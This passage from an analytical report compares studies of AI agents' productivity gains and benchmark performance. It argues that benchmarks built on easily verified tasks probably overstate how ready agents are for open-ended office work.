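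An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Claude Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This measures what a better model adds to a person's work, which is often what an employer wants to know. However, the study was a pilot with a single task, and no group worked without AI.

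All of this evidence concerns AI research, where users are experts in the technology and much of the work is programming. An accounts department might get less from the same agents because its staff are less able to spot and correct the agents' mistakes, or more because much of its work is routine. The closest evidence from an office is Salesforce's study of reports for sales meetings, which graded the reports but did not follow what happened at the meetings.

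### Work that is hard to score

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer one interpretation of the gap between benchmarks and everyday use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they argue that most tests of progress toward automated AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved fastest on such tasks. They see "a growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. In their own first tests, agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected.

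METR's results support part of this argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents may instead be behind on open-ended work but catching up. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving both on tasks that are hard to score and on those with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

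The two readings are more compatible than they seem. Agents can improve at both kinds of work while the gap between them grows, provided they improve faster at the checkable kind. There is good reason to expect that they will, because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can decide what counts as success. Benchmarks judge success in the same way, using end-state checks and answer keys. WorkArena, OSWorld and CRMArena-Pro therefore consist largely of the kind of task that training improves most, and their scores probably overstate how ready agents are for the rest of office work.

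The size of the overstatement is unknown, because both readings rest mainly on tests of AI research. Deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract is also open-ended, but it requires less originality than writing a publishable paper, so agents may already be better at it than at research. To find out, researchers could have experts compare agents' advice with that of human analysts, as GDPval does for finished documents, and repeat the test with each new generation of models.
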